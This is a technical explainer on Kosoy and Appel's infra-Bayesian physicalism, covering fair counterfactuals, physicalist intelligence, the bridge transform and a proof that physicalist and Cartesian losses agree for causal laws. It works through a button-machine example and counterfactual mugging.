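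The continuity that condition 1 requires is logical, not physical. Filan asked whether sleep or a general anaesthetic would break it, and Kosoy answered that neither would, provided the sequence of actions and observations continues from where it stopped.

Condition 1 also doesn't require the remembered observations to be true. Suppose the copy in B lived through its false past step by step, with the universe running G on the memory of one light and then on the memory of two. Every earlier action would then be real, and the policy would apply to the copy after all. The theory treats such a copy as a second branch of the agent's life, and no policy has low regret in both worlds.

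Condition 2 concerns the agent's computer. Suppose one of the agent's actions tells it to run a certain program, and the next observation reports the output. A destiny is consistent with y only if every such report matches the output that y assigns. If y gives 7 × 9 the value 63 and the computer has reported 64, no destiny that begins with this history is consistent with y, so the policy doesn't apply to this history. An agent can learn from computations only if it can trust the machine that does them, just as it has to trust its memory. For an agent without a computer, such as the one at the button machine, every history meets condition 2.

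Kosoy and Appel called this definition tentative, because they had only one result in its favour. The result is that the fair counterfactual for a policy doesn't depend on what the policy does after actions that it would never take. On the button machine, a policy that starts with left affects only three of the five histories: the empty one, left-light and left-dark. The 32 policies therefore give only 8 different fair counterfactuals, whereas they give 32 naive ones. This is a sensible property, but it has little to do with learning. Kosoy and Appel expected regret bounds to provide the real test, and Kosoy told Filan that they had proved none, although she thought that simple ones were within reach. (She has since proposed a regret criterion for an agent that learns mathematics by simulation.)

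### The loss of a policy

The agent's prior ζ gives each physicalist hypothesis Θᵢ a probability ζ(i). Since the hypotheses may use different sets of physical states, the agent can't simply average them. It first applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis, then forgets the physical states, and only then takes the average:

Br(ζ) = the sum over i of ζ(i) · pr Br(Θᵢ),

where pr forgets the physical state.

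Whether the agent averages hypotheses before or after applying the transform can matter when the hypotheses use the same physical states. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1. Under one hypothesis a screen shows the output, and under the other it shows the opposite digit. The screen depends on the output in both cases, so the universe runs the program. But if the agent averages the two hypotheses with equal weights before applying the transform, the screen may show each digit with probability 1/2 whatever the output is. The program then seems to make no difference to the screen, and the transform no longer implies that the universe runs it. Kosoy and Appel proved that averaging first gives the same result as transforming first if each hypothesis has its own set of physical states.

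The loss of a policy combines this average with the fair counterfactual and a loss function L on elΓ:

Lpol(π, ζ) = the largest expected loss θ(L) of any contribution θ in Br(ζ) that has all its mass on Cfair(π).

L can be any function on elΓ that satisfies the monotonicity principle. For a selfish agent, L is the physicalised loss, which depends only on the histories that the universe runs the agent through.

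An average of contributions lies within Cfair(π) only if each contribution does, since mass is never negative. A policy's loss is therefore the prior-weighted average of its worst-case losses under the separate hypotheses. The figures of 0.4 and 0.6 for worlds A and B are such averages. Lpol is thus the physicalist counterpart of the prior-weighted average that an infra-Bayes-optimal Cartesian agent minimises.

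The agent chooses a complete policy in advance and never updates its prior. Its observations matter only because the policy may give different actions for different histories. How much a hypothesis influences the choice of policy depends on how much the agent's actions matter under it. If the universe never runs G under some hypothesis, that hypothesis adds the same amount to every policy's loss, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. A hypothesis under which the universe runs the agent through nearly every possible history usually has little effect either, because nearly everything happens whatever the agent does. The agent therefore acts mainly on hypotheses that predict its existence and some particular course of experience, even though its prior doesn't have to favour them.

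### Physicalist intelligence

Lpol takes the agent's code as given and allows any policy, but a real program has only the policy that it computes. To score the program itself, Kosoy and Appel compare its own policy, G*, with policies drawn from a baseline distribution ξ. The physicalist intelligence of G is

g(G) = −log Pr[Lpol(G, π, ζ) ≤ Lpol(G, G*, ζ)], with π drawn from ξ.

With logarithms to base two, the result is in bits. The code now appears inside Lpol because both the fair counterfactual and the loss function may refer to it. For example, an agent that wants to maximise its own happiness needs a loss function that refers to its own code, but an agent that wants to maximise Alice's happiness doesn't.

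Suppose the agent has to enter a password of ten binary digits, with a loss of 0 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails, and its only hypothesis specifies the password. The baseline picks each digit by tossing a fair coin. One baseline policy in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 enters the right password, so a program that enters it has an intelligence of log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A program that gets only nine digits right has an intelligence of 0, since every baseline policy does at least as well. Raising the loss for failure from 1 to 10 would change neither score, because only the order of the policies matters.

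The scores for the button machine are lower. Under the earlier law that leaves the effect of a right press uncertain, the best policies press left and then, if the lamp lights, left again, for a loss of 0.5. The physicalist and Cartesian losses are equal here. Actions at the other three histories don't affect this loss, so 8 of the 32 policies achieve it. With a uniform baseline, a program that follows one of these 8 policies has an intelligence of log₂ (32/8) = 2 bits. A program that presses right first and then left if the lamp lights has a loss of 0.6. Sixteen policies do at least as well, so its intelligence is 1 bit.

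Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* uses the same kind of formula for outcomes. It takes the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, then takes the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal to get a score in bits. Physicalist intelligence applies the idea to policies and adds a baseline, which can greatly affect the result. Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior as the baseline. If the password were ten zeros, a policy drawn from such a prior might enter it with a probability of 1/8, so the program that opens the lock would have an intelligence of 3 bits instead of 10.

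The usual Cartesian measure of intelligence for arbitrary machines comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It is essentially a policy's expected reward under the prior that AIXI uses, so AIXI has the highest possible score. Kosoy criticised it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) because it depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, the reference computer that determines which descriptions count as short, and no theorem limits this dependence. The measure also assumes that the reward is one of the agent's observations. Physicalist intelligence allows other loss functions and solves part of the problem with the reference computer. If two simplicity priors never differ by more than a factor of 1,000, swapping one for the other as the baseline changes the score by at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. This argument doesn't cover the prior over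 hypotheses, because changing that prior can change how policies rank.

A high score also doesn't imply low regret. If a hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.001, a loss of 1 under it adds only 0.001 to the policy's loss. A program could therefore have very high intelligence and still fail completely if that hypothesis were true. Kosoy makes the same point about AIXI, which is optimal on average under its prior by definition but need not do well in any particular environment.

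### Why there is no physicalist AIXI

No program can compute AIXI's policy. This causes no difficulty in the Cartesian theory, where an environment responds only to actions, however they are produced. But a physicalist agent has to find its own code in the universe. An uncomputable agent such as AIXI has no code, so its physicalist intelligence is undefined.

No program can take AIXI's place by having an infinite score, either. A score is infinite only if the baseline has no chance of doing as well as the program. That chance is never zero, because a simplicity prior gives every computable policy a positive probability, including the program's own. If that probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the program's intelligence is at most 1,000 bits. Very intelligent programs must therefore have long descriptions.

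Kosoy and Appel considered extending the definition to non-uniform agents, which can draw on additional data that no program could compute. An ideal agent of this kind would have to follow the best policy for its own code:

Lpol(G, G*, ζ) = the minimum of Lpol(G, π, ζ) over all policies π.

G appears on both sides of this equation. Suppose the best policy for some code is to press left, and someone rewrites the code to press left. The universe may run the new code in different places from the old one, so the best policy for the new code may be to press right. A solution would be a code that follows the policy that is best for it, and it is not obvious that one exists.

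Ordinary programs can get close to this ideal because they can obtain their own source code through quining. An English example of the trick is the instruction *Write this phrase and then repeat it in quotation marks: "Write this phrase and then repeat it in quotation marks:"*. Anyone who applies the first part to the phrase in quotation marks will write out the whole instruction. A program can do the same by storing a template of its own text and filling the template's gap with the template itself. This gives it a complete copy of its code as data, without having to run or simulate itself.

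A physicalist agent could then reconstruct its code, substitute it for G in the formula for Lpol, and search through policies until it finds one whose loss is within some small ε of the lowest possible. It would then look up the action that this policy gives for its present history. If the search ends at the same policy whatever the history, that policy is G*, and the program's loss is within ε of that of the best policy for its own code. The search's computational complexity depends on the prior. Kosoy told Filan that it ranges from uncomputable, for a prior like AIXI's, to polynomial time for some very simple priors.

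Kosoy and Appel expected this construction to yield programs of arbitrarily high finite intelligence, but they had not proved it, and their 2021 article lists the question as an open problem. The article covers only a finite time horizon. There, a baseline that gives every policy a positive probability sets a maximum score, so the claim needs an infinite-horizon version of the theory. A loss close to the minimum also doesn't guarantee high intelligence. On the button machine, the best possible program has an intelligence of only 2 bits, because a quarter of the baseline does equally well. A proof would have to show that the baseline comes within ε of the minimum loss more and more rarely as ε shrinks. Each value of ε also gives a different program with a different minimum loss, because ε is part of the program's text.

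### Several programs for one prescription

Kosoy later pointed out that the instruction to follow the best policy for one's own code can have more than one solution. Two programs with different source code may both reconstruct their own code and search for the best policy for it. Each looks for its own code in the universe, so neither has to treat the other's actions as its own, and they may reach different decisions.

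She thinks this might help with a puzzle that Wei Dai describes in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. Suppose two of three players run the same updateless program, while the third follows causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes. Nobody knows which player is which. Two of them, chosen at random, play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each loses 1 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses 0 and the other loses 4. An updateless player in the game has an even chance of facing its twin, so cooperating has an expected loss of (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, while defecting has an expected loss of 3, since either opponent would defect too. The twins therefore cooperate. The causal player defects and loses nothing, so it seems to have no reason to become updateless.

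Kosoy suggests that the third player could be another program that follows the same prescription with a different text. Its choice need not be tied to the twins' choice, so it might defect too and do as well as the causal player. But the prescription doesn't determine which text to use, and the text can make a large difference to how well the program does. Physicalist intelligence doesn't determine the text either, because it compares each program only with other policies for the same text, so a twin that loses 2.5 and a defector that loses nothing could both have high scores.

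In her replies to Dai, Kosoy argued that some ambiguity of this kind is unavoidable, although her argument was about agents with different priors. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Any sensible decision theory swerves when the other driver is a rock that always goes straight. A theory that gave a unique outcome for every game would have to treat both drivers alike when it played against itself, so it would do worse against itself than the rock does against it. Dai was not persuaded that this answers the puzzle, because a rock is not a decision theory that an agent might be reluctant to give up. He also said that an arbitrary choice of prior would be an unsatisfying solution.

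Dai also objects that updateless agents know their own source code, while people don't know theirs. Kosoy has since replied that this is not really a problem for the physicalist theory. If the theory is used to give advice, the advice is to follow a procedure, which can obtain its own code by quining even though the person can't. If it is used to describe an agent, only whoever computes the score needs to know the agent's code. This defines physicalist intelligence for a person, but computing it still requires the person's source code. The advice also leaves open the part of Dai's question about how people should reason about the connection between their own decisions and those of others, because the procedure has access only to its own code, not the code of people who have never followed it.

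## Recovering the Cartesian loss in an environment without a computer

The intelligence scores for the button machine depend on the assumption that each policy's physicalist loss there equals its Cartesian loss. The second of two proof posts accompanying *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy, 2021) proves this equality for every causal law when the agent has no computer. The proof translates the law into a physicalist hypothesis, computes the bridge transform of that hypothesis, and compares the two losses for each policy.

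The button machine can illustrate every step. As before, a left press lights the lamp with probability 1/2, and a right press lights it with some probability q between 0.4 and 0.9. The losses need a small change so that the last press matters whether or not the lamp is lit. Pressing left when the lamp is lit still has a loss of 0, but pressing right when it is dark now has a loss of 0.6. The other two combinations have a loss of 1.

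### Translating the law

In the translation, the only programs are the agent's own code applied to each history, so Γ is the set of 32 policies. Φ is the set of eight destinies, so the physical world is only a record of what the agent does and sees.

If Λ is the law, the translated hypothesis is

ΘΛ = ⊤Γ ⋉ Λ.

Here ⊤Γ is the set of all contributions on Γ, which expresses total uncertainty about the policy, and ⋉ makes the destiny depend on the policy according to Λ. We get the members of ΘΛ by spreading a total mass of at most one over the 32 policies in any way, then dividing each policy's share among destinies according to some member of Λ for that policy. For example, one member puts a mass of 1/2 on the policy of always pressing left paired with the destiny left-light-left, and 1/2 on the same policy paired with left-dark-left.

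A policy y can occur only with destinies in which the agent acts as y prescribes. Let D(y) be the set of these destinies. For the button machine, D(y) has two members, one for each observation. Let P(d) be the set of policies that agree with the actions in the destiny d. A destiny fixes a policy's first press and its reply to one observation. The policy's other three replies are open, so P(d) has 2³ = 8 members.

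### One measure for every policy

The proof depends on a way of describing an environment by a single measure over destinies. Let w give each destiny a non-negative mass. Kosoy and Appel call w a polycontribution if the destinies in D(y) have a total mass of at most one for every policy y, and a polydistribution if this total is always exactly one. A polycontribution kernel takes a policy and returns the part of w that fits it:

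κ(y)(d) = w(d) if d is in D(y), and 0 otherwise.

The policy selects which destinies count but can't change the mass of any of them.

Every environment has this form. The mass w(d) is the product of the probabilities of the observations in d, without the actions, because the policy supplies them. If q is 0.4, each of the four destinies that begin with left has a mass of 0.5. The two that begin right-light have 0.4 each, and the two that begin right-dark have 0.6 each. The eight masses add up to 4, but any one policy selects two destinies whose masses add up to 1.

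The converse also holds, so that a kernel built from a polydistribution is always an environment. In an environment, a later action can't affect an earlier observation, and the condition on the totals is enough to guarantee this. For policies that begin with left, the condition is

w(left-light-a) + w(left-dark-b) = 1 for all actions a and b.

The sum stays at 1 when a changes and b does not, so left-light-left and left-light-right must have the same mass. This mass is the probability that the lamp lights after a left press.

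With a longer horizon, the same comparison works at every history. Changing what a policy does from a given history onward affects only the destinies that continue that history, so their total mass must stay the same. Each history therefore has a definite mass. The probability of an observation is the mass of the history that ends with it divided by the mass of the history just before the agent's last action.

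No such measure exists for the predictor described earlier, which responds to what the agent would do at right-light. The destiny left-light-left can have mass 1 under one policy and mass 0 under another, even though both policies are compatible with it, and no single w can assign it both masses.

A causal law amounts to a set of environments, so a set of polycontribution kernels can represent it. For each policy, the law returns the closed convex hull of the kernels' outputs. Kosoy and Appel call such a law a polyultracontribution kernel. The button machine's law has one kernel for each value of q from 0.4 to 0.9, plus the smaller contributions that every ultracontribution includes.

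### What a destiny fixes about the policy

The bridge transform has to find which of the agent's replies the physical state settles. For a translated causal law, these are exactly the replies in the destiny that occurs. Kosoy's Proposition 4.1 puts this as an equation, which in the notation used here is

Br(ΘΛ) = [⊤Γ ⋉ (Λ with α = P(d))]↓.

The part in brackets consists of the members of ΘΛ with each pair (y, d) turned into the triple (y, P(d), d). The arrow adds every contribution that results from removing mass or moving it to a smaller α. If the destiny is right-dark-right, α is the set of eight policies that press right at the start and again at right-dark. Nothing in the physical world depends on what the agent would have done at left-light, left-dark or right-light.

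To see why α can't be larger than P(d), suppose a candidate puts mass on right-dark-right with an α that includes some policy y′ that begins with left. Let s be the function that sends every policy to y′. The mass survives this replacement because y′ is in α. Forgetting α then leaves mass on y′ together with right-dark-right, which ΘΛ excludes, so the candidate fails. The first of the two proof posts, also titled *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, proves a similar bound for every hypothesis, limiting α to the computational universes that the hypothesis allows together with the physical state.

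The other half of the proof shows that α can be as large as P(d). Suppose q is 0.4, and let y be a policy that presses right first, then left if the lamp is lit and right if it is dark. The candidate has a mass of 0.4 on right-light-left and 0.6 on right-dark-right, each with its own P(d). Let s replace y with a policy y′ that differs only by pressing left at right-dark. The mass of 0.4 remains, now on y′ together with right-light-left, because the two are compatible, while the mass of 0.6 disappears because y′ is incompatible with right-dark-right.

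Under y′, the same environment puts a mass of 0.4 on right-light-left and 0.6 on right-dark-left. The remainder is just the 0.4 on right-light-left, which is part of this contribution, so it belongs to ΘΛ by downward closure. The same argument works for any replacement policy, because the surviving mass is on destinies compatible with both policies, and the environment gives each such destiny d the mass w(d) under either policy.

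This step requires the law to be causal. With the predictor, replacing a policy with one that differs at right-light could leave mass on a destiny that the new policy rules out. The transform would then have to count the reply at right-light as realised, even though the agent never saw the lamp light after a right press.

### The physicalised loss

The Cartesian loss is a function of destinies, but a physicalist agent's loss has to be a function of pairs (y, α). The physicalised loss bridges this gap by using H(y, α), the set of histories on which the fair counterfactual imposes the policy. An experienced history is a member h of H(y, α) followed by an action a, where every policy in α returns a on h. Writing X(y, α) for the set of experienced histories, the definition is

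Lphys(y, α) = min over ha in X(y, α) of [max of L(d) over destinies d that begin with ha].

The maximum gives each experienced history the loss of its worst continuation. The minimum then selects the experienced history with the lowest such loss. The values for three choices of α on the button machine are as follows.

| Replies that every policy in α shares | Policies in α | Lphys |
|---|---|---|
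| Right at the start | 16 | 1 |
| Right at the start, right at right-dark | 8 | 0.6 |
| Right at the start, left at right-light, right at right-dark | 4 | 0 |

In the top row, the universe stops running the agent after its first press. The destinies that begin with right have losses of 0, 0.6, 1 and 1, so the worst continuation has a loss of 1. An agent that is stopped early gets the highest loss among the destinies that begin with the actions it has already taken.

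The middle row describes a single complete destiny, right-dark-right. The experienced histories are the first press on its own and the whole destiny. The worst continuation of the first press still has a loss of 1, but the whole destiny has no continuation, so its loss is 0.6, which is the minimum of the two. More generally, when the experienced histories are exactly the beginnings of one destiny, the physicalised loss equals the Cartesian loss of that destiny.

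In the bottom row, the universe runs the agent after each of the two observations, so there are in effect two copies, which diverge after the first press. One ends with a loss of 0 and the other with 0.6. Taking the minimum counts only the better-off copy. This satisfies the monotonicity principle, a requirement that *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* later removes.

If α fixes no reply, the minimum is over an empty set. The definition doesn't specify a value for this case, although the largest loss of any destiny would be the natural choice. The case never arises for a translated causal law, because every destiny includes a first press.

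### The proof of equality

Kosoy's Corollary 4.3 states that, for every policy π,

Lpol(π, ΘΛ) = V(π, Λ),

where Lpol is the physicalist loss under the single hypothesis ΘΛ, and V is the Cartesian worst-case expected loss.

The corollary assumes that Λ is causal and that any report from a computer matches what the agent's code would return. The second assumption holds trivially for an agent with no computer, but it is included because the formal set-up also allows a computer that can run only the agent's own code. Together, the assumptions mean that such a computer can simulate the agent only on histories that the agent has already been through. Suppose an agent could use its first action to ask what it would do at some history it will never reach. A correct answer would have to depend on a reply outside the destiny, and a causal law can't make an observation depend on such a reply.

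The physicalist loss Lpol is the largest expected value of Lphys under any member of Br(ΘΛ) that has all its mass on Cfair(π). Allowing every member of Br(ΘΛ) but counting only its mass on Cfair(π) gives the same value, since deleting the rest of the mass leaves a smaller contribution that is still in Br(ΘΛ). So Lpol is the largest expected value, over Br(ΘΛ), of the function f that equals Lphys on Cfair(π) and 0 elsewhere.

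The expected value of f reaches its maximum at α = P(d). The bridge transform also contains contributions with smaller α, under which the universe runs more copies of the agent, but these can't raise the expected value because f never falls as α grows. When α grows, fewer histories belong to H(y, α), so y has to agree with π in fewer places and the pair is more likely to be in Cfair(π). There are also fewer experienced histories, so the minimum in Lphys can only rise.

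This step requires non-negative losses. When a larger α brings a pair into Cfair(π), f changes from 0 to Lphys, which would be a decrease if Lphys were negative. The corollary allows any real-valued loss, and the equality still holds for negative ones, but only because every negative loss counts as 0 in both theories. An ultracontribution contains all the contributions below its members, so the worst case leaves out the destinies with negative losses. Adding a constant to make all the losses non-negative avoids the problem.

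When α equals P(d), Lphys equals L(d), because the experienced histories are exactly the beginnings of d that end with an action. Each of these beginnings qualifies because every policy in P(d) returns the actions in d, and d itself shows that the computer's reports can be correct. No other sequence that ends with an action qualifies. If another sequence first departs from d at an action, the policies in P(d) return a different action there. If it first departs at an observation, P(d) contains policies that return different actions next, so the reply isn't realised.

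The last part of this argument needs at least two actions. Suppose the machine had only one button, the lamp lit with probability 1/2, and the loss was 0 if the lamp was lit and 1 if it was dark. There would be only one policy, and α could only be the set containing it. Every reply would count as realised, including the reply to the observation the agent didn't receive. The physicalised loss would be 0 whatever happened, while the Cartesian expected loss would be 1/2. The corollary doesn't mention this exception, which hardly matters for decision theory because an agent with one action has no decision to make.

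The physicalist loss is now the largest expected Cartesian loss that any policy y can produce under Λ, counting only destinies d for which (y, P(d)) is in Cfair(π). The policy y can be π itself. Since π agrees with itself everywhere, all its mass counts, so the physicalist loss is at least V(π, Λ).

For the upper bound, take any y and any environment in the law. If the mass on d counts, then y agrees with π at every history that d passes through, so d is also compatible with π. Causality, needed here for a second time, then ensures that the environment gives d the same mass w(d) under π. The destinies that count for y are therefore among those that π could produce, with the same masses. Since losses are non-negative, their total loss is at most the expected loss of π in that environment, which is at most V(π, Λ).

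The fair counterfactual requires slightly more agreement between y and π than the upper bound uses. If the destiny is right-dark-right, H(y, P(d)) contains right-light as well as right-dark, because the definition checks the agent's remembered actions but not its observations. So y must also agree with π on what to do after right-light, even though the agent didn't observe light. This doesn't affect the proof, since the extra condition can only exclude more mass, and y = π satisfies it anyway.

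### Both sides in numbers

Let π be the policy that presses right first, then left if the lamp lights and right if it stays dark. In the Cartesian theory, its expected loss is 0.6 × (1 − q), because π incurs a loss only when the lamp stays dark. The adversary picks q = 0.4, so V(π, Λ) = 0.36.

On the physicalist side, the agent's code might turn out to follow any of 32 policies. Sixteen begin with left, and the fair counterfactual excludes these at the empty history. Of the other sixteen, only four agree with π at both right-light and right-dark. These four differ in their replies at left-light and left-dark, which they never reach. Each leads to right-light-left with probability q and right-dark-right with probability 1 − q. The sets P(d) for these destinies give physicalised losses of 0 and 0.6. The largest expected loss is again 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, however the mass is spread over the four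 policies.

Each row of the next table represents four policies that differ only in replies they never reach, so the eight rows cover all 32 policies. The loss in each row is both the Cartesian loss and the physicalist loss.

| First press | If lit | If dark | Worst q | Loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Right | any | 0.30 | 0 |
| Left | Left | Left | any | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Left | Right | Right | any | 0.80 | 0.50 |
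| Left | Right | Left | any | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Right | Left | Right | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Right | Left | Left | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Right | Right | Right | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Right | Right | Left | any | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The adversary prefers a dark lamp against some policies and a lit one against others. A policy that presses right at the start and after either observation does worst when the lamp is likely to light. The physicalist loss reflects this dependence on the policy because the agent keeps the whole set of environments until it evaluates a policy.

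The hypothesis must also be totally uncertain about the policy. If it instead gave each of the 32 policies a probability of 1/32, the four policies that remain after supposing π would have a total mass of at most 4/32 = 1/8. The missing mass would count as a loss of 0, so the loss of π would be at most 0.36/8 = 0.045. This is a milder version of the "Nirvana" problem.

The result also depends on the monotonicity principle. If the agent judged a world by its worst-off copy, the loss of π would be 0.6 instead of 0.36. The bridge transform always allows the universe to run more of the agent than the destiny requires, so the adversary could add a copy that sees a dark lamp even when the recorded destiny has a lit one. The physicalised loss avoids this because an extra copy can never increase it.

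However, the corollary gives no reason to prefer the fair counterfactual to the naive one. The naive counterfactual keeps only π instead of four policies. The other three differ from π only at histories they never reach, so the loss is the same, as it is for every causal law that meets the corollary's assumptions. The two counterfactuals give different results when the universe runs the agent on false memories, which a causal law in this setting cannot describe.

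### Does regret carry over?

The corollary equates losses for each policy separately, which is stronger than showing that the two theories have the same best policy. It follows at once that the lowest achievable loss is the same in both theories, and so is each policy's regret:

Lpol(π, ΘΛ) − min Lpol(π′, ΘΛ) = Reg(π, Λ).

On the button machine, pressing right first and then responding sensibly to the lamp has a regret of 0.36 − 0.30 = 0.06 under either description.

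The equality also holds for priors over several translated laws, because both theories average a policy's losses over the hypotheses. Bayesian regret is therefore the same, and a policy is optimal for the translated prior exactly when it is infra-Bayes-optimal for the original one. Averaging the laws before translating them would make no difference. Kosoy proves that a mixture of causal laws is also a causal law, and its worst-case loss is the average of the worst-case losses under each law, because the adversary can choose independently for each law.

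Learnability concerns longer and longer horizons, while the corollary covers one finite horizon at a time. When the horizon is a fixed number of rounds N, the corollary is enough because its equality holds for each N. If regret divided by N goes to zero for the laws as N grows, it also goes to zero for their translations.

With a discount factor, the agent's life has no end, so it has to be cut off after some number of rounds N. If each round has a loss between 0 and 1, ignoring everything after round N changes the total by at most γᴺ, which is less than 0.0001 for γ = 0.99 and N = 1,000. If N grows quickly enough as γ approaches one, this error vanishes, and the regret against every law in a learnable class still goes to zero after translation. This argument needs only the finite corollary and does not give an infinite-horizon version of the bridge transform.

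Each element of Γ is a deterministic policy, so if an algorithm chooses actions at random, its coin tosses have to be among the agent's observations. Under the law, the coin must be fair and the adversary must be unable to foresee the tosses. Once the problem is in this form, a regret bound for the Cartesian law becomes a bound for its translation.

Cartesian learning theory, including its limitations, therefore carries over to a class of physicalist hypotheses that contains only translated causal laws. For example, the environments E and F, in which the first move leads irreversibly to heaven or hell, are still unlearnable after translation because the regrets add up to 1 for every policy.

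The corollary doesn't establish what regret is achievable if the prior also contains physicalist hypotheses other than translated laws, such as one whose physical states are configurations of fields, or one under which the universe runs several copies of the agent. Adding such hypotheses doesn't change any policy's regret against a translated law, but it may prevent any single policy from having low regret on the whole class.

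Translating a law also changes its weight in the prior. The translation identifies each history with the output of the agent's own code on that history, so a full description of the translated hypothesis includes the code. Very intelligent programs have long descriptions, as the argument about simplicity priors showed. If specifying the code adds 1,000 bits, a simplicity prior gives the translated law roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the weight it would otherwise have. Kosoy and Appel conclude that intelligent physicalist agents give little prior probability to a world with a Cartesian boundary, and that intelligent Cartesian agents give little prior probability to physicalism.

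A translated law with low weight is still learnable, since any positive probability is enough for per-hypothesis regret to vanish in the limit. But the bound on regret against a law is the Bayesian regret divided by the law's prior probability, so a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ makes the bound useless over any realistic lifetime. Kosoy and Appel suggest that the prior could measure description length relative to the agent's own source code. The code would then add almost nothing to the length of a translated law, and for selfish agents the two kinds of hypothesis might have roughly equal weight.

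## Where recovery fails because the environment simulates the agent

The proof that the physicalist and Cartesian losses are equal uses causality twice, so it doesn't cover environments that respond to what the agent would have done. Many standard puzzles in decision theory involve such an environment, usually a predictor. Kosoy and Appel point out that the equality can fail even for a fairly mild class of these environments, called pseudocausal. If the predictor works by running the agent's program, a selfish physicalist agent counts the simulated run as part of its own life.

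### Pseudocausal laws

Under a causal law, what happens to the agent can depend only on the actions it actually takes. Under a pseudocausal law, it can also depend on what the agent would do in a situation that doesn't arise, as long as that situation had some chance of arising.

*Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, an earlier article on infra-Bayesianism, gives the exact condition. If the law permits a probability distribution over destinies under a policy π, it must also permit that distribution under any policy π′ that differs from π only at histories to which the distribution gives probability zero. Every causal law meets this condition.

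The predictor inside the button machine violates it, because the lamp's response to a left press depends on what the agent would do at right-light, a history the agent cannot reach after pressing left.

The same thing happens in Transparent Newcomb. A predictor puts $100 in a transparent box if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the box full, will take only that box and leave another containing $1. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it can't show that the prediction was wrong. The law becomes pseudocausal if the predictor has a small chance of filling the box by mistake, because the agent can then see a full box even when the predictor expects it to take both.

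This chance to refute a prediction allows any pseudocausal law to be translated into a causal one. An adversary guesses the agent's policy in advance, and the environment behaves as if the guess were correct. If the agent ever contradicts the guess, it goes to Nirvana, an outcome with infinite reward. The adversary wants to avoid this, so it has to guess correctly. In Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, the adversary can guess wrong without sending the agent to Nirvana, so the translation fails.

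### Counterfactual mugging

On Filan's podcast AXRP, Kosoy describes a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that pays has an expected profit of $500,000 − $50 = $499,950, and one that refuses has an expected profit of zero. Causal decision theory refuses, because by the time the predictor asks for the money, paying can only lose $100. (In another version, an unknown mathematical fact replaces the coin.)

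This law isn't causal. When the coin lands tails, an agent that would have paid and one that would have refused have done exactly the same things, yet only the one that would have paid gets the money. But the law is pseudocausal, because the coin lands heads with probability 1/2 whatever the predictor expects. Two policies that reply differently to heads therefore differ at a history that may well occur.

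A slightly different version, with illustrative losses, shows how the physicalist loss can go wrong. On tails, the agent owes a debt, which the reward pays off.

| Coin | Agent's reply to heads | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Pay | 0.2 |
| Heads | Refuse | 0 |
| Tails | Would pay | 0 |
| Tails | Would refuse | 1 |

After this, the agent takes one last action. The wrong choice raises its loss to 1 whatever happened before, but both policies compared here make the right choice. The Cartesian expected loss is then 0.2/2 = 0.1 for paying and 1/2 = 0.5 for refusing, so a Cartesian agent pays.

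### When the predictor runs the agent's program

Suppose that on tails the predictor runs the agent's program on the history in which the coin landed heads, to find out what the agent would have done. If the debt then remains, every policy in α refuses on heads. The universe has therefore run the agent on that history, which the theory counts as one the agent has experienced.

The fair counterfactual applies to the simulated run, because the only earlier action in that run is the one that started the game, and the agent really took it. The physicalist agent therefore correctly treats its policy as determining the prediction. The problem is that the physicalised loss depends only on the best-off copy.

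Suppose first that the simulation continues to the end of the game and that the predictor's computer records the last action. If the coin lands tails, an agent that refuses has two copies. The real copy still has its debt, so its loss is 1, while the simulated copy was asked for money, refused and kept it, so its loss is 0. The agent's loss is that of its best-off copy, so refusing has a loss of 0 on tails as well as on heads.

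If the simulation stops as soon as the predictor has its answer, the simulated copy never takes its last action. The physicalised loss then uses the worst continuation, in which the copy makes the wrong choice and has a loss of 1. This is no lower than the real copy's loss, so refusing has a loss of 1 on tails.

| Policy | Cartesian loss | Physicalist loss, simulation stops | Physicalist loss, simulation continues |
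|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refuse | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the simulation continues, the physicalist agent refuses to pay, whereas the Cartesian agent pays. The loss for paying never changes, because the real copy already has a loss of 0 on tails.

The two theories disagree only if a simulated copy of the agent ends up better off than the real one, so running the agent's program isn't enough by itself to cause this failure. With the dollar amounts from the interview, the theories agree even if the simulation continues. On tails, an agent that refuses and its simulated copy both make no profit, while an agent that pays wins $1 million and its simulated copy loses $100.

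### Two suggested repairs

Kosoy and Appel list extending their theorem to some pseudocausal laws as an open problem and suggest two ways to approach it.

One option is to consider only predictors that stop their simulations early. Under the monotonicity principle, being stopped early is never better for a copy than continuing, so Kosoy and Appel expect the stopped copies won't be the best off and won't affect the loss. The table column where the simulation stops is an example.

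However, a discontinued copy can still be the best-off copy if nothing very bad could have happened to it later. If the wrong last action after refusing on heads raised the loss only to 0.1, the discontinued copy's loss would be 0.1. Refusing would then have an expected loss of 0.05, and the agent would refuse again.

This is less of a problem in a long game. Suppose that each round has a loss between 0 and 1, that a loss of 1 is possible in every later round, and that each simulation stops within n rounds of departing from the agent's real history. With a discount factor of γ, a stopped copy can then lower the agent's loss by at most 1 − γⁿ. This is about 0.01 when γ is 0.999 and n is 10, and goes to zero as γ approaches one.

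This estimate assumes that the universe runs no copies of the agent except the real one and the stopped simulations, so it doesn't prove that the two theories agree. The formula that establishes which computations are realised holds for causal laws, but Kosoy and Appel haven't extended it to pseudocausal laws or specified which of those the repair should cover. The repair also doesn't help when the predictor lets its simulations continue.

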